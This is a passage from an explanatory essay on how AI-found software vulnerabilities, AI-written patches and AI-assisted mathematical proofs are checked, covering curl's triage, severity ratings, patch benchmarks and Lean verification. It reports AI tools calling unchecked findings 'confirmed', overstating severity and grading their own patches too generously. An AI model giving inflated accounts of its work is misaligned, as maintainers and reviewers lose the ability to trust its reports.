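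I think 217 is too low, because Garrity's own search of public records found 442 entries in the public vulnerability register that he could attribute to Anthropic, and projects usually publish such entries along with a fix. Even so, 629 is only 12% of the 5,087 findings that maintainers had received. For most of the other 88%, outsiders can't yet point to a repair as evidence that the bug was real, though a busy maintainer can leave a real bug unfixed for months.

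Garrity adds that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442. That is a fair reply to alarming publicity about the bugs, but it's irrelevant to whether they are real, because the project was supposed to get them fixed before anyone exploited them.

### What the hashes in the ledger prove

Most ledger entries are deliberately unreadable, because publicly describing an unfixed vulnerability would help attackers. At first Anthropic publishes only a *hash*, a string of characters that a standard formula computes from the document describing the finding. Anyone who has the document can recompute the hash, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from its hash or to write a different document with the same hash.

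The document names the project, locates and describes the flaw, and includes the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings, and a separate hash of the proof of concept. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic publishes the document, and an outsider can check that its hash matches the one in the ledger. A match proves that Anthropic had written exactly those words by the time it listed the hash, so it can't have raised the severity afterwards or rewritten a vague suspicion to fit a bug that somebody else found. Anthropic also promises never to remove a hash, which makes it harder to hide failures.

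The dates are weaker evidence. Each entry's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic says it can be earlier than the day the hash was first computed or listed. Proving that a finding existed in June therefore requires a copy of the ledger that someone outside Anthropic saved in June. Outsiders do sometimes record some of what Anthropic publishes. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), posted to a security mailing list the day after the dashboard first appeared, quoted its totals but not the hashes.

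A matching hash also doesn't show that the finding is correct, because Anthropic can compute a hash for a mistaken report as easily as for a sound one. Different hashes don't show that two entries concern different bugs either, because reports that describe the same bug in different words have hashes that look unrelated. Nobody outside Anthropic could therefore have counted the duplicates before Anthropic marked them. More than 30,000 candidates aren't in the ledger.

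### Too few people to check the reports

Between 22 May and 2 November, the outside firms reviewed about 27 findings a day, while the number of candidates grew by about 91 a day. If Claude stopped searching now, the firms would need more than three years to review the rest at that pace.

Delays in reporting can also make findings inaccurate. Garrity found 18 bugs in the September ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Those findings were probably correct when Claude made them, but they were out of date by the time Anthropic reported them.

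Sending reports faster doesn't help much if maintainers can't keep up, and some had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down. The best-documented case is curl, which used to pay outsiders for valid reports. It ended this bug bounty in January 2026, after six and a half years, because AI-generated reports had made triage unsustainable, according to SoftwareSeni's *curl bug bounty shutdown and the open source incidents*.

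This removed one reason to send junk, but reports kept coming, and many of the later ones were good enough to need proper attention. In October the project received about ten new reports a day over a weekend and the following days, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Stenberg spent most of that week sorting them.

Since 26 October, curl has asked researchers to post low- and medium-severity reports in public, keeping only high and critical ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hopes that outsiders will help assess reports and check fixes. He admits that the change doesn't reduce the work for each report and gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. He can't ignore these flaws, because if curl refuses to register a genuine vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will register it.

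GitHub and Microsoft tried filtering the reports before maintainers saw them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how, in a pilot of Microsoft's MDASH system, the companies turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. This is much easier on the maintainers. Whether it is also good for security depends on how many real vulnerabilities were among the findings left out, which we can't infer from the number of reports.

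Anthropic, by contrast, has launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project's code and sends the results straight to the maintainers without human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that by October the company had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had reviewed about 6,000, so it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity". Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as an optional fast track for established, important projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious bugs.

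Maintainers who join can tell Anthropic which inputs to treat as hostile and how they rate severity, which should prevent some misunderstandings. The usual 90-day deadline before publication doesn't apply unless Anthropic later validates the finding. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that raw reports from Anthropic were as good as people's and sometimes better. When a report comes with a real exploit, he said, it is "basically job done for an engineer", since the engineer can verify it right away.

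The service may be worthwhile for a project like that, but it leaves all the checking to the people who know the code best, and in curl's case those people were already overloaded.

### Bugs in curl that earlier searches missed

Finding out what an AI system failed to report is harder than checking whether its reported bugs are real. But several groups have searched curl one after another, and each new bug they find is one that the earlier searches missed.

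Before Anthropic's Mythos examined curl in the spring of 2026, other AI tools had already examined it, mainly those of AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI. Stenberg (2026) estimates that they led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. Mythos then found only one more vulnerability, but this did not mean that curl was nearly free of them. AISLE (2026) reports that a wave of research followed and that the project published 18 vulnerabilities with a single release, a record at the time, including six from AISLE.

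Much the same happened in August. On the 24th, Stenberg wrote that Mythos had reported no further flaws in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security had listed none. AISLE then ran its own system and sent curl 29 reports. Within days, the maintainers had accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*).

Fort uses the result to advertise AISLE, but the comparison is better than most. Stenberg had published the empty results before AISLE began, and curl's maintainers decided which reports counted. The score of "six to zero" is still a little unfair to Mythos and Codex Security. Both tools had searched curl before, and the project had fixed what they found, so this was a comparison of what each could find in the leftovers. (AISLE had also searched before, which makes its six more impressive.)

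AISLE hadn't found everything either. curl published 24 vulnerabilities with its next release, on 14 October, and had confirmed another five within two days, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*. Somebody had proved that one of the bugs fixed in October could let an attacker run code on another person's machine, though only after "a long series of bad luck". In November, Anthropic's scanner found the five vulnerabilities mentioned earlier.

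Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, confirms that AISLE is now credited with 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or individual. This is strong evidence that the company is good at finding bugs in curl, but it doesn't measure recall, because curl, like OpenBSD, has no complete list of its flaws.

### Testing recall on known bugs

Researchers can measure a system's recall on bugs that have already been fixed. They run the system on a version of the software from before the fixes and count how many of those bugs it finds. Microsoft has tested MDASH this way on past Windows bugs. This is a sensible test for a company to run, and a low score would be a serious concern.

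A high score is harder to interpret, because the list contains only bugs that somebody managed to find. A system that rediscovers every one could still miss all the bugs of some kind that no person or tool has ever noticed, and those matter most if the claim is that AI can find flaws people can't. CyberGym has a similar bias, because the random testing that found its bugs is good at causing crashes but bad at finding flaws like the wolfSSL certificate forgery.

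Old bugs may also be easier for a model to find than new ones, because the fix or a blog post about it may have been in the training data. A system that does well on two parts of Windows with a long history of bugs might do worse on a part that few people have studied.

The August searches of curl avoid most of these problems, since nobody had published the six bugs when Mythos and Codex Security searched and found nothing. Both tools had zero recall on those six bugs in that search. But six bugs from one unusually well-tested program are hardly a fair sample either, and they are by definition bugs that both tools had missed.

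### Filters that discard real bugs

A system can also find a real bug and then dismiss it as a false alarm. Most AI bug-finders use a second round of models to filter out false alarms, which is hard because the model must be right that no possible run of the program triggers the reported bug.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models dismiss real bugs as false alarms. The study used 200 warnings about Android drivers, the code that connects the operating system to hardware. The warnings came from two ordinary static analysers, tools that study code without running it. People had confirmed that 40 were real bugs and 160 were false alarms. When GPT-5.5 decided which warnings to discard, it discarded between 11 and 18 of the 40 real bugs, depending on the method.

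In one of the bugs, for example, the driver checks that a user-supplied number is no greater than 16, then uses it to control how many items it copies into a list with 16 places. Anyone who reads those lines will probably think the copy is safe. But the number is stored in 64 bits and can be negative. A very large negative number passes the check, and when the driver copies it into a 32-bit variable, the upper half is lost and the number can become 17. An earlier AI filter and human reviewers had both dismissed the warning about this bug.

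Li and colleagues built EVIDENT, which uses a program called Frama-C/Eva to decide whether to discard a warning, instead of leaving that decision to the model. The model writes a small test program, called a harness, that contains the relevant code and sets up the conditions in which it runs. Eva then works out which values each variable could have. It errs on the side of including too many values, so if none of them causes the reported error, the error can't happen in the harness. EVIDENT discards a warning only in that case and leaves the rest for a person.

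If the model writes a harness that assumes the user's number is between 0 and 16, Eva will correctly prove that the harness is safe, but the real driver will still have the bug. EVIDENT therefore makes the harness allow every value that the number's type permits, and checks that the harness includes the steps named in the original warning.

With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT discarded 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the 40 real bugs. That left 98 warnings for a person to read, 40 of them real. The filters that let the model decide had higher overall accuracy, by 2 to 5.5 percentage points, because they discarded more false alarms. I think this is a good reason to distrust accuracy here, because a real bug that the filter discards may stay in the driver for years, while a false alarm that gets through wastes an afternoon.

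EVIDENT had zero misses out of 40, but with a sample that small, its true miss rate could be as high as about 7%. Li and colleagues also concede that their checks don't guarantee that the harness preserves every way of triggering the bug.

Other filters, including those in AnyPoC and MDASH, have thrown out real bugs. When a company says it reduced thousands of findings to a short list with hardly any false alarms, readers should ask how the same filter performed on known bugs.

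### What a clean report is worth

Suppose that 90 out of 100 programs have a serious vulnerability, and that a scanner flags 80% of those programs and never raises a false alarm. It will flag 72 programs and give the other 28 a clean report, but 18 of those 28 have a serious vulnerability that it missed. So even with a scanner this good, a program with a clean report is more likely than not to have a serious vulnerability.

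The clean report is still useful because it lowers the chance of a flaw from 90% to 64%. But that result depends on the 80% detection rate, which nobody knows for real software and which changes with the effort spent. Someone who had stopped the OpenBSD search after 50 of its thousand runs would probably have missed the 27-year-old bug. An attacker may be willing to pay for more runs, or may use a different system with different strengths.

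Formal verification can do better than a search for bugs because it relies on proof. Someone states precisely what a program must always or never do, then uses software to help prove that this holds for every possible input. A correct proof rules out every error of the kind it covers, including those a search might miss. EVIDENT uses a modest version of this, proving that one particular error can't happen in one small piece of code.

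The main obstacle is the amount of computation that precise analysis takes. Li and colleagues say it is impractical to analyse something like the whole Linux kernel precisely enough, so they have a model cut out a small piece first. Methods that need less computation can cover more code, but they leave many warnings that they can't rule out and someone has to review.

A proof also covers only the property that somebody thought to state. Even if someone correctly proved that wolfSSL never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, wolfSSL could still accept a forged certificate for a bank. A proof may assume that the hardware works, or that another part of the program never passes on a negative number, and an attacker can violate the second assumption if the code allows it.

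## What is left to judge once a bug has been reproduced?

Somebody has to choose the rule a program should obey before anyone can test or prove that it does. Many arguments about AI findings begin only after the bug has been reproduced and everyone agrees on what the program did. The maintainers must still decide whether they meant to prevent that behavior, how much harm it could do and what change would fix it. In November 2026 the curl project made these decisions in public for 45 findings.

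### curl's verdicts

curl joined Anthropic's OSS Scanner at the end of October. On 5 November it received an automated email announcing 45 security vulnerabilities. Each came with a written report and a reproducer, and many also had a suggested patch. By 18 November the maintainers had reached a first verdict on all of them, which Stenberg published:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
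| "Just a bug" | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The five vulnerabilities include the only finding that Claude had rated medium, which curl lowered to low. (The email also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the maintainers hadn't yet analysed.)

The completely wrong finding described curl's correct behavior as a flaw. The suggested patch would have made curl less secure by replacing that behavior with one that had the vulnerability described in the report. A reproducer can't protect against this kind of mistake, because running it shows only how curl behaves and doesn't establish whether that behavior is correct.

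In his October talk, Stenberg said that reaching such a verdict takes hours to days, and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. Even at two hours each, 45 findings would take one person more than two working weeks. The better reports take longer because nobody can dismiss them at a glance.

### Is 11% unusually low?

It is lower than curl's average for 2026, according to Stenberg. The share of ordinary bugs is also much higher than usual, at 36 of the 45 findings, or 80%. Earlier in the year, about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received turned out to be "just a bug".

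But curl has recently been raising the bar for a low-severity vulnerability, so more of the far-fetched problems now count as ordinary bugs. Claude had rated 44 of the 45 findings low severity, so nearly all of them were close to that bar. Some would probably have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier, though nobody has reassessed them by the old standard. Stenberg takes this into account and still concludes that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities.

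The source of the reports also matters. Someone who sends curl a single report may already have discarded several findings that looked trivial, but nobody had filtered these 45.

curl's experience with Mythos in the spring was similar. daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), a page of Stenberg's blog that also carries his account of the Mythos scan, describes a report that reached curl on 6 May with five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg found the word "confirmed" a little amusing, since only the AI had confirmed them. After some hours of digging, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and called another just a bug. The other three were false positives, because they concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already described.

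One in five is a better rate than 5 in 45, but the numbers are far too small to show that Mythos judged security better than OSS Scanner did. Only four more confirmed findings in November would have made the rates equal, and the standard was lower in May.

The Mythos report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, with barely any false positives among them. So in both scans the AI system was good at noticing odd behavior in the code but poor at deciding whether it mattered for security. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that AIs are still bad at telling bugs from vulnerabilities and at rating severity, but that human reporters are bad at both too. The mistakes are mostly overstatements, since he considers it "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem.

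### Why the code alone can't settle it

A program that runs any command typed into it has a severe security flaw if it is a comment box on a public website, but it is working as intended if it is the command line on someone's own computer. The code that runs the command could be identical in both. Whether the behavior is a flaw depends on who can type into the program and what that person was already allowed to do, and the code may show neither.

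A project's threat model is supposed to supply such facts. This is complicated for curl because many people use it as a library, libcurl, built into other programs. Those programs' developers choose libcurl's options, and the documentation explains what they must take care of. Suppose the documentation says that a program must never use a connection after closing it. A reproducer that does so might crash every time, but the fault would lie in the reproducer.

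Stenberg complains of two other kinds of finding that can be reproduced. In one, an AI model has put together a sequence of calls or a combination of options that nobody is likely to use. In the other, the unexpected behavior happens every time, so the developer of any affected program should notice it on first trying the feature. That can make it less serious than a rare fault, which can go unnoticed in a finished product for years.

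Both arguments depend on facts about other people's programs. Stenberg estimates that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, and no one has surveyed how all of them use it. When curl's maintainers say that a combination of options never occurs in practice, they are estimating, though probably much better than a model could from the source code, because they have spent decades hearing from users.

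Some of the makers' intentions are in writing, and AI systems can use them. According to Stenberg, AI analysers can detect when code doesn't do what its comment describes, which older tools couldn't do. People can also apply a project's written rules on its behalf. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a bug-finding effort of the same name, run with the security company Trail of Bits, in which engineers reproduced the evidence for each finding and checked it against the project's documentation before any maintainer saw it. OpenAI says this step was needed because frontier models still produce many false positives.

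Written rules won't cover every case, though. curl has basic guidelines for severity, but its maintainers often look back at how they judged recent vulnerabilities. An outsider who knows the guidelines but not those decisions could easily get a borderline case wrong.

### Severity ratings for 27 vulnerabilities

A bug's severity can affect a project's release schedule. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl released version 8.23.0 a few weeks early because of one report about "a rather significant flaw". A project that did this for every alarming report would constantly be making emergency releases.

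Echo, a software supply-chain security company with a commercial interest in the subject, compared the severity ratings for some of the flaws that Mythos had found. By 22 May, 88 of these had become published advisories, and 27 of the 88 had entries in the public vulnerability register. For those 27, Help Net Security gives Mythos's ratings alongside the ones that came from independent scoring and the affected maintainers:

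| Severity | Mythos | Independent scoring and maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Mythos had overstated the severity of 13 of the 27 flaws and understated it for one, in the command-line data processing tool jq. Only one of the eight flaws it had rated critical kept that rating.

The worst disagreement was over Temporal Server, which runs long sequences of tasks for businesses and isolates them in areas called namespaces. Mythos rated a flaw critical because an attacker could control tasks in other people's namespaces. Temporal's maintainers gave it a low score, 2.3 on the usual ten-point scale. An attacker would need a namespace that already held a privileged internal credential, and could then reach only tasks they already knew about.

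Mythos again chose critical for a flaw in MinIO, a system for storing files. Human professionals at an outside security firm rated it high. The people who run MinIO settled on medium, because the attacker must already hold the login token of the system's top administrator and even then can only read data.

Temporal's rating fell by three levels and MinIO's by two. The totals in the table imply that the other 11 overstated ratings were each off by one level, and professionals might well differ by that much. The comparison shows that Mythos's ratings lean high and that the critical ones need checking before anyone reschedules work because of them, but it doesn't show that the ratings are useless. The 27 aren't a random sample of what Mythos found, since all of them had reached a published entry.

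The right-hand column is also not ground truth in the way that a crash is. A maintainer knows how customers normally set up the product, but some will set it up badly. Whether a rating should reflect the normal set-up or the worst plausible one is partly a matter of convention.

### Fixes for complex vulnerabilities

When an AI system suggests a patch, the patch also has to be judged, because it can be wrong even when the rest of the report is true. The curl maintainers found some of OSS Scanner's patches almost exactly right. More often, someone had to work through the long report and write the fix.

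The password manager company 1Password tested AI patches on a large scale in 2026. Its researchers chose six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, including the Linux flaw "Copy Fail" and flaws in Chrome and the mail server Exim. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet explain in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that they wanted recent flaws whose official fixes touched several files, functions or code paths. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026) in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* that models may already have seen the fixes for older flaws in training.

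Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each wrote 540 patches for each flaw. That was 20 patches for every pairing of three working arrangements with nine prompts, some of which contained wrong information. The researchers excluded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model seemed to have looked up the official repair. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these results for the remaining 6,080:

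- 26.0% fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered.
- 20.1% fixed it but also altered the program's behaviour, for example by rejecting valid inputs along with malicious ones.
- 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both.

With carefully vetted, correct guidance in the prompt, 31% of the patches were clean fixes, compared with only 15% when the prompt gave wrong information about the cause or the remedy. The headline 26% therefore depends partly on how many misleading prompts the researchers included.

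Patches in the middle group raise the same problem as curl's 36 ordinary bugs. A reviewer can't tell whether a patch wrongly rejects a valid input without knowing which inputs the makers regard as valid.

### Trail of Bits' objections

Trail of Bits published a rebuttal in September. Wheeler reports its main objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. Trail of Bits objected that the original researchers, in some prompts, told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test their work, and that they used only the default reasoning settings, not the highest available. It also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches, or 86%, blocked the exploit that came with the task.

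Trail of Bits has an interest here because it was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, and the 1Password paper criticises two of that project's patches. Trail of Bits counted 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in the first week (*Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026). 1Password also has an interest, since it used the paper to launch a new research unit. The paper's authors all came from Trail of Bits, according to Hussain (2026) in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*. Hussain also used to work there and is critical of the paper.

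The objections about prompts and settings are fair if we want to know how well a careful team could do with these models. They matter less if we want to know what happens when a hurried developer passes on a mistaken diagnosis, which is closer to what 1Password says it was modelling. 1Password has since acknowledged feedback that its constraints may have held the models back.

Another criticism concerns the grading of the patches, which the two models under test did themselves, grading both their own patches and each other's. flyingpenguin's polemic *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* points out that, by the paper's own account, these grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time. It also cites the paper's example of Copy Fail, whose first official repair contained a small counting error that the Linux developers corrected one commit later. The graders had the uncorrected version as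 their answer key. The researchers later found the same error in 248 of the AI patches. The graders had caught it in 24 of them.

This mistake made the models look better. If the graders passed all of the other 224 patches as clean, correcting those grades would lower the clean-fix rate from 26.0% to about 22%. The models may have done worse than the paper says and still have been able to do better under fairer conditions, as Trail of Bits' objections suggest.

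### Why a blocked exploit can leave the flaw in place

The 86% figure can't replace the 26% figure, and Wheeler notes that Trail of Bits itself calls the 86% far too generous as a measure of repair. A complete fix has to block the supplied exploit, so at most 86% of those 3,067 patches are complete fixes. The real share could be far lower, because a patch can block one dangerous input without removing the underlying fault.

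*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an old flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. mruby compiles a program into simpler instructions, which a second component then runs. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into a single list. In one unusual kind of assignment, two extra values count towards the 15, so packing should start at 13 ordinary arguments. One line of the compiler used 14 instead, so calls with 13 were left unpacked. The second component still handled the 15 arguments as a packed list, and used an ordinary value as the list's address in memory.

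The crash happened in the second component, and an AI agent put its patch there. The patch checks that the value is a list before reading it. This stops the supplied exploit, but the compiler still fails to pack the arguments. Other routines that read arguments lack the check, so a similar assignment still makes mruby read memory it shouldn't. If the first argument is itself a list, it passes the check, and mruby treats its contents as the whole set of arguments. The program then continues with the wrong data without crashing. The developers instead corrected the number in the compiler.

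1Password saw something similar in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications. A flaw in Spring AI let a user's text reach a component that could run it as code. Both models often tried to neutralise certain characters in the text, but the right repair was to switch to a restricted component that can't run dangerous code. More than a third of the patches that 1Password counted as fixing a flaw were fragile in this way.

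Shen and colleagues measured how much stricter checks lower pass rates, testing each patch in three ways on a benchmark of 213 C and C++ tasks. When a patch only had to stop the original exploit, the top three agents passed more than 97% of the time. When it also had to stop other crashing inputs for the same flaw, their pass rates fell to between 75% and 82%. When the patched program also had to behave properly on harmless inputs, they fell to roughly half. There were 67 tasks that none of the 11 agents solved.

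These tasks are harder than average because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose repair lies outside the chain of function calls that ends in the crash. An agent that patches the function where the program crashed is patching the wrong one. Some acceptable patches may also fail their last test, which compares the program's results with those of one reference repair, because an acceptable patch could behave slightly differently from that repair.

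Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) found that the best agents of early 2026 correctly fixed about 71% of a more varied set of 63 crashes, up from about 52% for a 2025 agent. A success rate for AI patches is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which flaws the test included and what a patch had to do to pass.

Checking a patch properly takes a lot of work. Wheeler quotes Mierczuk and colleagues as arguing that anyone who understands a complex vulnerability well enough to judge a patch with confidence could often have written a good one. If so, someone who couldn't have fixed the flaw probably doesn't understand it well enough to approve the fix, even if a test that used to crash no longer does.

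### When the maintainers are wrong

Maintainers, whose verdicts have served as the standard so far, also make mistakes. The Linux developers' first repair for Copy Fail was one. flyingpenguin describes another, in which the maintainers of freenginx, a web server, rejected a Trail of Bits patch in favour of their own, which let any client crash the server. He calls the two cases a human success rate of "zero for two". Two cases can't establish a rate, but they show that an official repair can't be assumed correct. When Shen and colleagues audited the repairs for their benchmark by hand, they found that some changes developers had labelled as security fixes didn't remove the root cause, and they dropped those tasks.

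Overloaded maintainers also have a motive to reject reports. Every confirmed vulnerability means an entry in the public register, an advisory, and work for everyone who has to install the update. Stenberg says openly that he intends to decline more reports because the problems don't hurt users or existing applications. He may well be right about nearly all of them. But an outsider can't tell from the verdict alone whether the maintainers rejected a report because it was silly or because they were exhausted.

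Outsiders can correct maintainers' factual claims about a bug more easily than their decisions about what the software is meant to do. If the maintainers say that a repair works, a single input that still triggers the flaw proves them wrong. But they have more authority than anyone else to say that libcurl was never meant to protect programs that ignore its documentation, because they decide what protection to promise. Calling a flaw "just a bug" often combines such a decision with the factual claim that no real program is exposed. Someone who could not have found the bug could still refute that claim by pointing to one widely used application with the supposedly absurd combination of options.

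curl has invited people to do this. Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, explains how outsiders can take part now that the project handles minor reports in public. A new report gets the label ASSESS, and anyone may comment while the maintainers make up their minds. They then change the label to NONE, LOW or MEDIUM. Anyone who disagrees can object, and the maintainers can reassess if the argument is "reasonable and convincing". All 45 of the OSS Scanner findings went through this process, so a sceptic can read each report and dispute the verdict.

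The maintainers still decide whether an objection is convincing, though a reporter who fails to persuade them can appeal.

Outsiders were already checking curl's fixes before the change. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces a set of vulnerabilities and fixes, researchers feed them to AI models to look for similar mistakes nearby or gaps in the fixes. For minor flaws, they can now find an incomplete fix before the release instead of after it. Reports of more serious flaws are still private, so outsiders can't help with the judgments where a mistake would do the most harm.

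## How are AI results in mathematics checked, even when the proof is too long to read?

Mathematicians seldom have the kind of argument that curl's maintainers had, because the wording of a conjecture usually fixes in advance what would prove or refute it. More often, the difficulty is the length of the proof. People can check some AI results by hand in a few minutes and others by reading a paper closely, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026 is too long for anyone to read.

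### A counterexample anyone can check

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. If two different inputs give the same output, the map has no inverse, because the output doesn't determine the input. The map's *Jacobian determinant* is calculated from its rates of change. Close enough to any point where the determinant isn't zero, different inputs give different outputs. The Jacobian conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has an inverse that is also a polynomial map.

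On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the conjecture is false, in a post so casual that its wording became the title of Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. He credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the answer. Terence Tao wrote the map out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. It takes three numbers, x, y and z, and returns these three:

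1. (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
2. y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
3. 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Two calculations show that this map refutes the conjecture. One is to find different inputs with the same output. If x and y are 0 and z is −1/4, nearly everything vanishes and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). Now try x = 1, y = −3/2 and z = 13/2. Here xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The first number is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. That is (−1/4, 0, 0) again. (The input (−1, 3/2, 13/2) gives it too.)

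The other calculation is the determinant, which must be constant for the conjecture to apply. Anyone who knows some calculus can quickly find that it is −2 when x, y and z are all 0. Showing that it is −2 everywhere takes more algebra, which is tedious by hand but trivial for a computer algebra program. A determinant built from polynomials like these could have had 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them cancel. (Tao's post gives the number as 1,299, but his formula comes to 1,329. The slip doesn't affect the counterexample.)

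*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verified the map on the day of the announcement using Isabelle, a *proof assistant*, which is software that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. Formal verification was hardly necessary here, because a patient student can check the map by hand. Finding it was much harder, and Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force would ever find such a map. The counterexample refutes the conjecture in three or more dimensions and leaves the two-dimensional case open.

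Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude in September 2026 to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit number, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Anyone could confirm the answer with one multiplication.

### Proofs that people read

Other results, including some that refute a conjecture, have no such shortcut. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that, for points on a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. No single arrangement of points can refute this, because it is a claim about growth. A disproof has to describe arrangements of more and more points and prove that the number of such pairs grows faster than he conjectured, and then somebody has to follow the proof.

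An internal OpenAI model produced such a disproof in May 2026. Nine mathematicians from outside the company verified it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). A machine check apparently followed within weeks. A mathematician quoted on skybrian-links recalls that on 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete formal version of "the Erdős counterexample", which he had steered ChatGPT into writing. The same mathematician found the code sometimes horrible and sometimes decent, but style doesn't affect whether a proof assistant accepts a proof. The result therefore probably no longer depends on the nine mathematicians' reading.

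The minimum spanning tree problem is to find the links that connect all the points of a network with the lowest total weight. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that solves it without random choices, in time proportional to the network's size. Computer scientists had wanted such an algorithm for decades. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, quotes the three in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's 6.2 Astra). Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

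Running the algorithm couldn't have replaced checking the argument, because even a million right answers wouldn't show that the algorithm is right, or fast, on every network.

Simplifying a proof is also a better check than reading it through, because a person can accept a step without understanding it but can't easily shorten a step they don't understand. The three checkers put their names to the result, so they had a reason to want it to be true. But they posted a paper that other specialists can read, and the same was true in May.

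### Seventeen million lines of Lean

The *zeta function* takes a complex number and returns another, and it encodes the prime numbers. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros lie on one line in the complex plane, where the real part is 1/2. If true, the conjecture gives the best possible bound on how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

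On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he steered the work, starting in a simpler area of mathematics and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code for Lean, the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians. He published no paper because the written-out versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day.

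People claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong, as Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026). Yet within about a day, the developers and users of Lean had declared full confidence in the 17-million-line proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), their joint statement, relies on four criteria from a blog post published eight days before the proof.

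Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published that post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), because people were starting to treat "checked in Lean" as the end of any argument. He thought it was good evidence, but that anyone given AI-written Lean code should first ask four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that people have in mind?
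2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not something that merely looks like it?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it take advantage of a bug in Lean?

Nobody has to read a proof written in Lean to check it. Lean turns the code into a very long series of elementary steps, and a small part of the program, the *kernel*, checks every step against fixed rules of logic. If the kernel is sound, a person only has to understand the lines that state the theorem and define its terms.

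### Is it the right theorem?

Those lines can be easy to get wrong. Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that if n is at least 3, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. He gives a two-line Lean version that looks right and compiles, but it covers all "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. The statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake is harmless in one way, because any attempt to prove a false statement would fail. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. If the code accidentally required n to be both more than 3 and less than 3, no n would qualify, so the statement would be true of every n and a proof would take a line or two.

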